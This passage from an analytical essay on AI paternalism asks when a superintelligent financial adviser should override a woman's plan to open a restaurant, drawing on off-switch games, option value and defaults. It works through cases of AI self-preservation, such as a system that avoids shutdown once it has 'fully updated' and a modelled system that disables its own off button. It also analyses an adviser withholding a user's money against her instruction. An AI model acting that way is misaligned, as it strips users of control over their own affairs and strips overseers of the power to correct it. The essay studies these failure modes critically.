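This point led to a dispute. As Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, objected to the research programme of Russell's group at Berkeley. The article *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the objection.

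The article describes a hypothetical AI system that considers three possible accounts of what is truly valuable and believes that humans know which is right. When it starts to act on the first account, it sees its programmers walking towards the off switch and concludes that this account is wrong. It cannot tell which of the other two is right, but the humans can, so it seems better to let them switch it off and carry on alone than to pursue a compromise. Up to this point the system behaves as the off-switch game predicts.

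But the system can also avoid being switched off, keep observing the humans until it has learned which account is right, and then pursue that account more effectively than they could. Once it has "fully updated" in this way, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it also has a reason to resist being switched off now, while it is still uncertain.

The woman's adviser could reason the same way. Suppose she is angry about its warning and decides to close the account. The adviser is not yet sure what she wants from the next ten years, but it expects to be after reading her correspondence for six more months. It calculates that she would be better off if it kept control of her money until then. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to learn from her, but it can do that without her being in charge.

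The article argues that making the system believe it can never learn the answer by observation, an obvious remedy, undermines the reason for deferring. The system gains from letting people decide only if what they do is a good guide to what is valuable, and in that case it can also learn by watching them. Giving the system doubts that no evidence could settle doesn't help either, because it would average over them and act as if it had a fixed goal. An adviser that permanently gives 40% credence to hedonism averages in this way when it combines the theories into a single p.

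Her insistence is also weaker evidence if the adviser predicted it accurately. If the adviser knew she would insist, its forecast of 0.8 already took that into account, so hearing her insist does not change the forecast.

How worrying this is depends on whether the fully updated adviser would be right. If it had learned exactly what was good for the woman, its refusal to defer would harm only her autonomy. In the article's version of this point, most of the problem would be solved if anyone knew how to specify a starting point from which a superintelligence would reliably learn people's true values. The danger is that an adviser stops deferring when it becomes confident, whether or not it is right.

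### Confident and wrong

Astral Codex Ten caricatures the danger as a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine welcomes people's views on the colour because it is unsure which one they prefer, but it is certain about making the paperclips.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a worked example using cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. The human has one of two equally likely sets of preferences. A risky action is worth 2 to her under one set and −50 under the other, and a safe action is worth 1 under both. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong in the AI system's formula for her welfare, which would make the system value the risky action at 54 when its true value is −50.

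A system with this error takes the risky action whichever preferences she has, even if it correctly infers them from her orders. In 5% of games, the system has this error and her preferences make the action a disaster. This lowers her average payoff by 2.5 units, and since she can never gain more than 2 in a game, she does better not to play.

Adding an off switch does not help if the system decides for itself whether to obey it. The faulty system treats her order to shut down as more evidence about her preferences, and its formula never rates shutting down as the better choice, whatever she prefers. If the programmers instead force it to obey the switch, she can order the safe action first and shut the system down if it disobeys. She then earns 1 in the 90% of games without the error and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. This still fails if the system finds a way to avoid situations in which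 the switch works.

In Carey's other example, which involves no sign error, a person repeatedly picks the better of two actions that the system puts in the same category. The system records the same action every time, so its predictions appear perfect, and it takes over and does the worse one. An adviser could easily make this mistake about work. If it has one category for exhaustion, covering both a good night in the kitchen and a bad week in an office, it might predict hour by hour how tired she will be and still misjudge whether the restaurant is good for her. Checking its predictions of what she does would not reveal the error.

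The theorem about rational humans does not cover such cases because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are sound. Carey thinks a shutdown button is most needed when other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on the rest of the system being free of errors. He suggests a small, separately verified module that shuts the system down on command, and a system with no incentive to remove it. For the adviser, an equivalent might be a simple rule, outside the forecasting system, that the bank pays once the woman has confirmed her instruction twice.

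Under such a rule, when the adviser is right and she is wrong, she loses the 40 units that a block would have saved. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether it is a feature or a bug that a system's deference rests on its uncertainty. Carey argues that it is a bug, while Milli and colleagues, who studied how such systems learn over time, see advantages in a robot that does not always obey. Both can be right, since disobedience helps the person when the system's model of her is accurate and harms her when it is not. The adviser cannot find out whether the model is accurate by consulting that same model.

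### Hearing an answer without following it

Neth argues that even a machine with a sound model of people might not defer, for two reasons. The first is that it might not value learning. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem about free information applies to agents that maximise expected value and are certain that they will revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally refuse free evidence because the evidence might mislead it, and so can an agent that thinks it may revise its beliefs badly. Neth points out that exact revision is too hard to compute in many realistic cases, so a machine that understands its own workings should expect to make mistakes sometimes.

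The other reason is that the assistant might value learning but doubt what it hears. Alice may say yes to please someone, deceive herself about what she likes, or bargain by hiding her real wishes. The assistant may also mishear her. Suppose it thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to her. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answers always reveal her real preference. If more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, asking is worth less than 40, so the assistant should book without asking. Neth shows that for any rate of misleading answers above zero, there is some level of prior confidence at which the assistant stops deferring.

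This case also shows the difference between listening and deferring. If 2% of answers are misleading, an assistant that must follow Alice's answer gets about 39.7, while one that can ignore it gets 40, because it books regardless of her answer. Free information never hurts a machine that keeps the final decision. The theorem therefore gives an adviser a reason to always ask the woman what she thinks, which is much weaker than a reason to do what she says.

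Neth considers the objection that a machine which doubts what it hears is right not to defer. He agrees that this is rational given what the machine believes. But he replies that the off-switch game was supposed to provide safety without anyone having to specify the machine's prior beliefs correctly, and once signals can mislead, safety depends on those beliefs. In the restaurant case, p is therefore only as trustworthy as the adviser's starting assumptions. If the adviser is calibrated, those assumptions have passed some test, at least for choices whose results somebody could check.

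### Facts that only one of them has

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows, and also knows U. A superintelligent adviser, however, would know many facts that the people it advises don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side has private information. It keeps the other assumptions that favour deference: the human is perfectly rational, both sides want the same thing, and asking has no downside.

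In the paper's main example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
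| **She has version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **She has version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she cannot tell which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse if she has version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree if she has version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. This gives an average of 1 over all four cases. They do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. Running the older code is worth 1 on average, and she then approves the newer code only if she has version 2.0. This raises the overall average to 7/4, so the best policy includes acting without permission even when the human is perfectly rational.

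Part of the benefit comes from what she learns from being asked. The assistant asks only about the newer code, so she knows which code it has as soon as it asks. If it queried every payment, she couldn't learn this from the question. If it stays silent about the groceries and stops her only over the restaurant, she can take the interruption as a warning.

Garber and colleagues show that an assistant may defer less to a person who is better informed. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the woman can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the best policy is to ask about only one of the two kinds of code. Their average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, although the assistant consults her less. If she ignores what the assistant's questions reveal, extra information can lower the payoff, and the assistant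 may then have an incentive to keep her less informed. Garber and colleagues do not claim that such examples are common in real life.

They find that, at the extremes, one side can make every decision with no loss. This is possible when that side already knows everything relevant that the other knows, or when the other can tell it everything. An adviser could always leave the choice to the woman if it could convey all its evidence to her, and would never need to if she could convey all of hers to it.

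The two conditions are mathematically symmetrical, but one would be harder to meet than the other. The adviser's forecast might draw on thousands of failed restaurants and millions of transactions, more than she could absorb before the landlord wants an answer. She might need only an evening to explain what she knows about her own hopes. The result therefore favours letting an adviser decide if it knows far more than its users.

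However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people cannot write down exactly what they want. The woman may not be able to say how many seventy-hour weeks a kitchen of her own is worth to her, but she can recognise, when the adviser shows her the forecast, that she still wants the kitchen. The adviser can then learn something from her decision that it could not have learned by talking to her beforehand. It will have less to learn after watching her make a hundred such decisions.

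## Irreversible harm and the value of delay

If the landlord can wait a month, the adviser can hold the woman's transfer and learn more before deciding whether to send or block it. In the 1970s, economists studying land that people could develop but never restore worked out what this kind of delay is worth.

### Option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can make the project less worthwhile, in which case an efficient policy restricts it. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a motorway around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

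The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the reasoning with a forest. The owner can clear it for farming now, clear it later or keep it, but cannot restore it once it is cleared. Keeping it is worth 320 if it contains valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. Clearing it later is worth 140. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely and clearing the forest today is worth 200.

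Keeping the forest for good is worth 190 on average, which is less than clearing it today. But an owner who waits can keep a valuable forest and clear a worthless one, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 140 = 230. Clearing the forest today is right only if it is worth more than 230. In general, an irreversible act has to be worth more than waiting to decide, as well as more than the average value of the alternative.

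Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If K is the future benefit of keeping the land and D is the future benefit of developing it, the option value is

E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D]),

where E means the average over everything the owner might learn. The left-hand term is the value of choosing after the facts are in, and the right-hand term is the value of choosing in advance. For the forest they are 230 and 190, so the option value is 40. It is never negative, because an owner who learns more can still do what she would have done anyway. It does not depend on a dislike of risk. But it exists only if she will learn something by waiting and can still act on it.

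### Holding the transfer

Suppose the probability p that the restaurant is a mistake is 0.7. As before, blocking a good restaurant costs the woman 60 units (C_I), and allowing a bad one costs her 40 (C_D). This comparison leaves out the autonomy cost for now. If a pause costs her d units and reveals whether the restaurant is a mistake, the adviser's options compare as follows.

| | Average gain over sending the money at once |
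|---|---|
| **Send the money** | 0 |
| **Block it for good** | 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 28 − 18 = 10 |
| **Pause, then block only a bad restaurant** | 28 − d |

The pause is better than sending the money while d is below 28, and better than blocking while d is below 18. A permanent block loses 18 units on average, all of it borne by the women with good restaurants. If another tenant takes the premises during the pause, a woman with a good restaurant loses 60 units. That makes d equal to 0.3 × 60, or 18, so the pause is no better than a block.

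A pause is worth at most the smaller of p × C_D and (1 − p) × C_I. Both are 24 when p is 0.6, the threshold for overriding, but the smaller is only 3 when p is 0.95. Delay is therefore most useful when the adviser is nearly undecided. Like a doctor's test, a pause is the best choice over a middle range of p. If d is 5, the adviser should not block until p is above about 0.92.

The loss of autonomy, A, strengthens the case for waiting. If A is 10, blocking at once gains nothing. After a pause, only the 70% of women whose plans turn out to be mistakes suffer that loss, so the average gain is 28 − 7 − d, or 21 − d.

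But a month will rarely remove all the uncertainty. Suppose the adviser's inquiries are right 80% of the time. A bad report raises p from 0.7 to 0.90, and the adviser blocks the money. A good report lowers p to 0.37, and the adviser lets the money through. The average gain from pausing is 18.8 − d, which beats an immediate block only if d is below 8.8. If the inquiries are right only 60% of the time, even a good report leaves p at 0.61. The adviser would then block the restaurant whatever it learned, so the woman would have waited a month for nothing.

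A superintelligent adviser may learn little by waiting, since it has already studied thousands of restaurants. It could still find out whether she wants this one as much in four weeks, or whether the chef she is counting on will sign. If p is 0.7 because the adviser is undecided between theories of well-being, another month will not help. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if the ignorance "cannot be resolved".

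Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information about the land arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning". But much of what the woman needs to know doesn't arrive with time. She can find out whether she enjoys feeding strangers six nights a week only by doing it, so holding on to her money would postpone the discovery. She would learn far more from running a market stall, or from taking a lease she can end after a year, and would still keep most of her savings.

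Repeated pauses can also amount to a block. If each month of delay loses her 2 units but is expected to yield information worth slightly more than that, the adviser can justify another month twelve times in a row. By then she would be 46 and still have no restaurant, and she could not appeal because the adviser had never refused her. For each pause, the adviser should state the question it needs answered and set a date on which the money goes through unless the answer is bad.

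### Damage on both sides

In the forest example, the cautious choice is to do nothing, but in other cases both acting and waiting do permanent damage. The OECD chapter notes that in climate policy, no one can recover money already sunk into controlling emissions or reverse the warming that happens during a delay. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) ask when a government should take preventive measures at once, even though it expects to learn more about the risk later.

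Irreversibility can also raise or lower the adviser's threshold for blocking, depending on which mistake is harder to undo. If the woman could leave the lease after a bad first year, C_D might fall from 40 to 15, and the threshold would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. If instead she could easily find similar premises next year, C_I might fall from 60 to 20, and the threshold would drop to 0.33.

Death is the clearest permanent harm that can result when an adviser wrongly defers to someone. An adviser can also allow permanent harm by deferring to someone who fails to act. A man who puts off seeing a doctor about a lump may miss the months in which surgery would have worked, and a student who ignores a scholarship deadline may never get another offer.

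Wrongful intervention can also do irreversible harm. A woman kept out of her own kitchen from age 45 to 55 does not get those ten years back. She may become more timid or stop making her own plans, and after enough overrides she may be unable to manage without the adviser.

A superintelligence might be able to repair much more of this damage than anyone can today, but not all of it.

| Damage | Usual cause | Could a superintelligence repair it? |
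|---|---|---|
| Lost savings | Deference | Yes, if it can replace the money |
| Illness or injury | Deference | Probably more and more often |
| Death | Deference | No |
| A missed chance | Either | It could offer a similar one, but not the same one |
| Years in a life she did not choose | Intervention | No, though a longer life would make them a smaller part of the whole |
| Changed character | Either | Only by changing her again |
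| Dependence on the adviser | Intervention | Yes, by teaching her and then stepping back |

Most of the damage that looks easiest to repair comes from deference. If the adviser could make up for most of the woman's loss after a failure, C_D might fall to 10 and the threshold for blocking would rise to 0.86. The adviser would often do better to let people try things and help them afterwards.

Death is different because better medicine makes it a greater loss. Someone who dies at 55 today may lose thirty years. If people could expect to live to 200, the same person would lose 145. So a superintelligence that could repair almost any other harm would have more reason to keep people alive and less reason to protect their money.

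However, the adviser can count a future repair only in proportion to its probability. If it lets an 18-year-old smoke because it is 90% confident that lung cancer will be curable by the time she needs a cure, a tenth of the original C_D remains, which could still be very large.

### Gratitude after the fact

Suppose the adviser blocks the restaurant and five years later the woman thanks it. She has won a promotion, paid off her flat and come to like an orderly life. Her thanks would not prove that the adviser was right.

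But she came to value order during five years that the adviser chose for her, and she could have come to approve of the other path too. If the restaurant had opened and failed, she might have found office life unbearable and been glad of her four years in the kitchen.

Her thanks are strong evidence that the adviser was right only if she would have been much less likely to give them had it been wrong. If 90% of women the adviser rightly blocks are later grateful, but only 20% of those it wrongly blocks, her thanks raise the probability that the restaurant was a mistake from 0.7 to 0.91. If people adapt so well that 80% of the wrongly blocked are grateful too, her thanks raise it only to 0.72. An adviser that also chose what she read and whom she met might raise that 80% to 90%, and then her gratitude would be no evidence.

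In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined two people of sound mind with different religious or philosophical beliefs, and a psychological process that could convert each to the other's view. Rawls held that we may not impose the process on them, even though each would afterward sincerely endorse their new beliefs.

Gratitude is better evidence that an intervention was right when the intervention didn't change the person's values. The man who nearly drank anti-freeze wanted to stay alive both before and after his rescuer grabbed his arm, and he only learned a fact. The adviser can check whether the woman's earlier and later values agree in the same way. Before deciding, it could ask her what would make her think in five years that the choice had been a mistake. If she said "never having tried", her later contentment in the office would not be enough to show that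 the intervention was right. Her earlier answer is not final either, since she may change her mind for good reasons, but the adviser had less influence over it.

For training, Anderson and colleagues recommend measuring delayed outcomes, such as whether users have fewer regrets, instead of relying on approval at the end of each conversation. That makes sense for an assistant that only talks, but if an adviser can override people, training it to reduce regret would reward overrides that change what people regret.

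### Warnings, pauses and defaults

The adviser has several options that are milder than a permanent block.

| Measure | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Autonomy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warn** | She loses C_I only if the warning wrongly puts her off | It saves C_D if she heeds it | Little or none |
| **Ask for confirmation** | She loses a minute | It saves C_D if the instruction was a slip | Very small |
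| **Pause** | She loses d, or all of C_I if she misses a deadline | It saves C_D if she or the adviser learns enough in time | Small at first, growing with the delay |
| **Set a default she can undo** | She loses little if she opts out, and more if she never gets round to it | It saves C_D for as long as she leaves it alone | Small if she knows about it and can easily leave |
| **Block** | She loses all of C_I | It saves all of C_D | All of A |

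*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) argues that a conversational AI system should owe its users the loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. When a question involves a risk such as tobacco or gambling, the system would usually answer it and add a warning or a helpline number. It would refuse only egregious requests. Erickson suggests that the choice between warning and refusing might depend on how severe, likely and sudden the harm is, and whether it affects other people. Heavy-handed warnings work less well because people resist pressure, so Anderson and colleagues would let users choose in advance between an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks a problem through with them, and a "coach" that challenges them.

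Asking for confirmation catches a different kind of error, the mistaken order. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, model a person who wants a robot to do A or B but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The robot acts only when she has given the same order a set number of times in a row, and it restarts the count if her order changes. The delay from each answer reduces the value of the result by 1%.

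If the robot obeys the first order, it does the wrong thing 10% of the time. If it asks her to confirm once, that falls to about 1.2%. Allowing for the delay, the arrangement's value to her rises from 0.89 to 0.96, where 1 means getting what she wants immediately. One confirmation is best, because a second has few errors left to catch and lowers the value slightly.

The model assumes that her mistakes are random slips, such as typing an extra zero in the amount, and asking her to confirm helps with those. Confirmation does nothing about a considered mistake, because if she has misjudged the restaurant, she will confirm her instruction every time.

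A pause can prevent mistakes made in a passing mood. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) used changes in American state laws since 1970 to estimate the effect of making buyers wait a few days for a handgun. They found that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%, depending on the controls used. Only the suicides bear on paternalism. A pause is unusually well suited to preventing them, because the harm is permanent, the impulse often passes, and someone who still wants the gun next week loses little by waiting. The woman may have wanted her restaurant for twenty years, so a few days are unlikely to change her mind.

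A right to cancel a purchase afterwards seems to do much less than a waiting period beforehand. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed American businesses that must offer such a right and found that customers rarely use it. Perhaps few of them regret their purchases so soon. But a right to cancel helps only people who notice their mistake and act on it, whereas a waiting period applies to everyone.

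Defaults rely on the same inertia. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied automatic enrolment in a 401(k), an American workplace pension, where employees join unless they opt out. Many more employees took part under automatic enrolment. A substantial share also kept the default contribution rate and fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as investment advice.

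Later research found a much smaller effect on savings. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. A calculation in the style of the early studies put the average effect at 2.6% of income. Allowing for what happened over the following years reduced the estimate to 0.6%. On a salary of $50,000, the first estimate is $1,300 a year and the second is $300.

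Choi and colleagues give four reasons for the gap. Employees who had to sign up for themselves gradually caught up. Many people declined the automatic increases. Across a larger group of 21 plans, only 43% accepted the first one, while earlier research had suggested about 85%. Many left their jobs before they were entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions. Workers who left also withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts as cash. Nine firms are a small sample, but Choi and colleagues cite similar withdrawal rates among more than 2 million savers.

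So a default that people can undo saves less of C_D than it first appears to, because many people do undo it. The data don't show how many were right to. Cashing out a pension may be a good use of the money if it pays the rent between jobs, but perhaps not if it pays for a holiday. Choi and colleagues suggest making savings from previous jobs harder to withdraw. That would increase saving, but it would also turn part of the default into a block, which has a higher C_I and A. The weak results of a mild measure do not by themselves justify a stronger one, because people may have had reasons to leave the default.

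### What AI companies tell their assistants

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The December 2025 version tells the model to point out when a request seems to conflict with what the user is trying to achieve, and then to respect the user's decision. When the model acts on someone's behalf, it should prefer steps that are easy to reverse and check with the user before taking consequential ones. The document bars it from adopting goals beyond those its instructions imply, and specifically from acting as an enforcer of law or morality.

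Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, reaches similar conclusions by different reasoning. It says Claude should care about users' long-term flourishing, but avoid paternalism and respect decisions that are theirs to make. If a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour her autonomy. Claude should pause for human confirmation before destructive actions. If it declines to help, it should say so rather than secretly do a worse job.

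Both documents therefore allow warnings, requests for confirmation and some refusals, especially where someone may be about to harm herself. Neither gives the model general permission to block or deceive people for their own good. They differ more in what restrains the model. The Model Spec limits which goals it may pursue, while the constitution gives it a concern for the user's welfare and relies on its judgement to limit how it acts on that concern. The constitution therefore leaves more room for the model to give help that nobody asked for and to act on a mistaken view of what is good for the user.

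Both were written for assistants that people can usually do without. If a chatbot refuses to help the woman with her business plan, the refusal is a minor inconvenience because she can write the plan herself. But if an adviser that controls her accounts refuses to send the money, it overrides her decision, and she can't open the restaurant. A rule about when an assistant may decline therefore needs to become stricter as the assistant gains control over people's affairs.

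### Preserving people's power to reach their goals

Heitzig and Potham would give an AI system a different aim altogether. Instead of estimating what is good for the woman, it would try to preserve and increase her power, which they define as her ability to reach a wide range of goals she might have. The system does not need to know which goals are actually hers. For each possible goal it estimates C, the chance that she would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. In the version they favour, her power in bits is

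log₂ (sum of C² over all the goals).

Someone who is certain to reach whichever of eight goals she chooses has log₂ 8, or 3, bits of power. Squaring C makes reliable options count for more, so a goal she would reach half the time adds only a quarter as much to the sum as a certain one. The full objective combines everyone's power over time and gives extra weight to the people who have the least.

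In the restaurant case, this aim gives the system a reason to check before paying, because her savings can fund many plans until she spends them on one. It also gives the system a reason to pay eventually, because otherwise she could never reach her goal of owning a restaurant. The system would avoid arguments about hedonism, since it doesn't judge which goals are worth having.

But it would still be paternalistic. Heitzig and Potham expect the system to give someone the means to harm herself only if it believes that she most probably won't use them that way. It would be protecting her future options instead of her welfare, and the two can conflict. A woman who has a child or enters a convent gives up many options for one thing she values more. The objective counts the lost options in full, even if she is happy with the exchange.

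Heitzig and Potham acknowledge other possible side effects. The system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them to coordinate. In one of their simplified models, the system usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It usually leaves a pause button working, but may disable that too if people can do far more with its help than without it. Such an adviser would have a stronger reason to prevent the woman from switching it off as she became more dependent on it.

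Some researchers suggest making the system plan as if there were always a small chance that it would break down or start working against people. It would then have a reason to make sure the person it advises could still read a lease and manage her own accounts. The researchers have so far analysed this only in theory, and call for independent attempts to find its faults.

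## One system advising billions: shared errors

The woman's adviser may also run the accounts of a billion other people. If it learned about restaurants mostly from records of a recession, it will underrate restaurants everywhere and block many other people's good plans for the same reason it blocks hers. Errors like these are correlated, meaning that a mistake about one person makes a mistake about another more likely.

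### How correlation spreads an error

Suppose each of N people has an error with variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of the total is the sum of N variances, each σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

σ²[1/N + ρ(1 − 1/N)].

The term 1/N shrinks towards zero as N grows, because independent errors cancel out. The other term approaches ρ, so shared errors remain no matter how many people the adviser serves.

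Suppose the adviser makes one decision for each of a billion people and has a 1% chance of getting each decision wrong. If a wrong decision counts as 1 and a right one as 0, σ² is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. The expected number of wrong decisions is 10 million whatever the value of ρ. The standard deviation, which measures how far the actual number tends to be from 10 million, depends heavily on ρ.

| ρ | Standard deviation | What could produce it |
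|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,100 people | Every mistake has its own separate cause |
| 0.000001 | About 100,000 | The error rate is equally likely to be 0.99% or 1.01% |
| 0.01 | About 10 million | The error rate is equally likely to be 0% or 2% |
| 1 | About 100 million | There is a 1% chance that the adviser wrongs everyone, and otherwise it wrongs nobody |

A correlation of one in a million between people's errors is too small to detect by looking at two people, but across a billion people it makes their total error about thirty times more variable than if the errors were independent.

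### Harms that do not simply add up

Correlation between errors doesn't change the expected harm. If each wrongful block does 60 units of harm, the expected total is 600 million units in every row of the table, and each person faces the same 1% risk. The threshold for overriding, p*, also stays the same, because it depends only on average harms. Anyone who thinks a 1% chance of wronging a billion people is worse than wronging 10 million for certain therefore needs a further premise.

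Shared errors may do more harm than independent ones because some harms grow faster than the number of people affected. If the adviser wrongly blocks one restaurant in a hundred, diners can eat next door, but if it blocks them all, suppliers close as well and cooks have nowhere to work. Suppose the adviser serves a billion people, has a 1 percent chance of wronging each of them, and does total harm proportional to the square of the number wronged. The expected harm is then proportional to the square of the mean number wronged plus the variance. With people counted in millions, that sum is 100 when errors are independent, about 200 when the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.01, and 10,000 when ρ is 1.

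Other harms grow more slowly than the number of people affected. A student who misses a place at university may suffer more if all her rivals get one than if they miss out too, because employers will compare her with them. The premise needs checking for each kind of harm, and it is most plausible where people depend on one another.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can lower the average result even when nothing unusual goes wrong. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the algorithm can be the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, even though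 the two would hire better people in total if neither used it.

Suppose two firms are hiring from a large pool in which one candidate is outstanding and the rest are alike. Each firm's own evaluator ranks her first 60% of the time, and an algorithm available to both does so 80% of the time. If both firms use their own evaluators, at least one spots her in 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84% of cases. If both use the algorithm, they miss her in the same cases, so one of them hires her only 80% of the time. (These figures ignore the small chance that a firm hires her as a lucky second choice.) But neither firm would gain by switching back alone, because its chance of hiring her would fall from 40% to 36%.

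The loss occurs because the firms compete for the same candidates. If each firm had its own pool, the more accurate algorithm would be better. The result therefore has little bearing on an adviser that tells one person whether to have an operation, but it is more relevant to one that tells everyone which careers to pursue.

The loss also has a limit. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) generalises the model and shows that when firms choose their own methods, total welfare is never less than half of the best possible. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) explains that a firm that could gain from independent information will seek it out. But the firm can do this only if it is free to leave the shared algorithm, and an adviser that overrides people takes that freedom away.

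Hedden and Raghavan also respond to the fear that a shared algorithm would shut some people out of every job. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one, whichever algorithms the firms use. They accept that this reply fails for film awards, because every jury could honour the same actor. Overrides are more like awards than jobs, since nothing limits how many restaurants an adviser can block.

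### Finding and repairing a shared mistake

If the adviser stops a woman from opening a restaurant, nobody can see what it would have earned, but a statistician can usually compare her with similar women who opened theirs. If the adviser has stopped all of them, there is no comparison group. A shared error can therefore last much longer than a scattered one, and its harm grows roughly in proportion to how long it lasts.

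In some ways a shared mistake is easier to deal with. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a single algorithm can make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because the outcomes follow directly from its ranking. One correction then reaches everyone. A sudden wave of bankruptcies after an update would also stand out against the previous year. Mistakes are most likely to go uncorrected when their harm is slow or invisible, as it is when a restaurant is wrongly blocked.

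Once someone has found the mistake, other people have to help repair it. The Court in *Addington v. Texas* relied on doctors, family and friends to correct a wrongful commitment. If these people all consult the adviser that made the mistake, they will probably repeat it. Similarly, if 1% of people forget how to run a business without the adviser, the rest can teach them, but if everyone forgets, no one can.

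This premise changes the threshold. Suppose other people's help would reduce the cost of a wrongful block, C_I, from 60 units to 20, while the cost of wrongly deferring, C_D, stays at 40. The threshold is then 0.33 when help is available and 0.6 when the same mistake has left the helpers unable to help. But a shared failure to intervene can also leave them unable to help, which raises C_D. For example, if everyone loses their savings in the same crash, nobody has money to lend.

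### Experiments in living

Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people should try different "experiments of living" so that everyone can see in practice what each way of life is worth. An adviser that steers everyone towards the life it rates highest would stop most of these experiments.

Hedden and Raghavan give this worry a mathematical form and call it perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. In their simulation, people take turns choosing between two options with unknown success rates, and each person picks the option that has done better in the results they can see. Under monoculture, everyone sees all the earlier results. Under "polyculture", people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results, apart from a few early results that everyone shares. After 1,000 people had chosen, the combined results pointed to the better option more often when there were more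 groups. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that separate groups have the advantage whenever enough people take part.

A single adviser can rule out a good option for everyone because the first few people to try it were unlucky. Suppose that 60% of people who leave an office job for kitchen work do well, compared with 50% of those who stay. If an adviser lets three people make the move and blocks everyone else when fewer than two of them do well, it has a 35% chance of permanently ruling out the better option. If five separate advisers each run their own trial, the chance that all five rule it out is about 0.5%.

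A shared adviser could avoid this by experimenting deliberately. Some algorithms give extra weight to options whose value is uncertain, in order to keep learning about them. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that users would accept such an algorithm in its pure form, because nobody wants to buy a car that is probably worse in order to inform later customers. They add that large platforms such as Google and Netflix do some experimenting anyway. The objection is stronger for an adviser that can override people. If it pushed the woman into a restaurant so that others could learn from her, it could not justify this even as paternalism, because it would be using her for their benefit and not acting for her own good.

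If the adviser defers, people can test their own plans. A woman who goes ahead with her restaurant risks her own money, and others learn from what happens to her. The threshold is based only on her own good, so what others learn is a separate reason to defer.

According to research that Hedden and Raghavan cite, a small share of people who like taking risks can do enough experimenting for a whole population. An adviser could then override the cautious majority without much loss of knowledge, but the cautious seldom propose anything it would want to block. It would most often override the risk-takers, from whom everyone else learns.

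### Deferring produces shared errors too

People who decide for themselves also make mistakes in the same direction as one another. Hedden and Raghavan mention that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. People's forecasts of their own feelings are biased too. If the adviser defers to everyone, biases like these will affect a billion decisions at once.

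People's errors are also correlated, so a shared adviser should not be compared with people who err independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters. At those correlations, the standard deviation in the billion-person example would be about 31 to 54 million people. Even an adviser with perfectly correlated errors would raise it only to 100 million, two or three times as much. The comparison is rough because those forecasters were answering the same questions, whereas people make different decisions about their own lives and probably share fewer errors.

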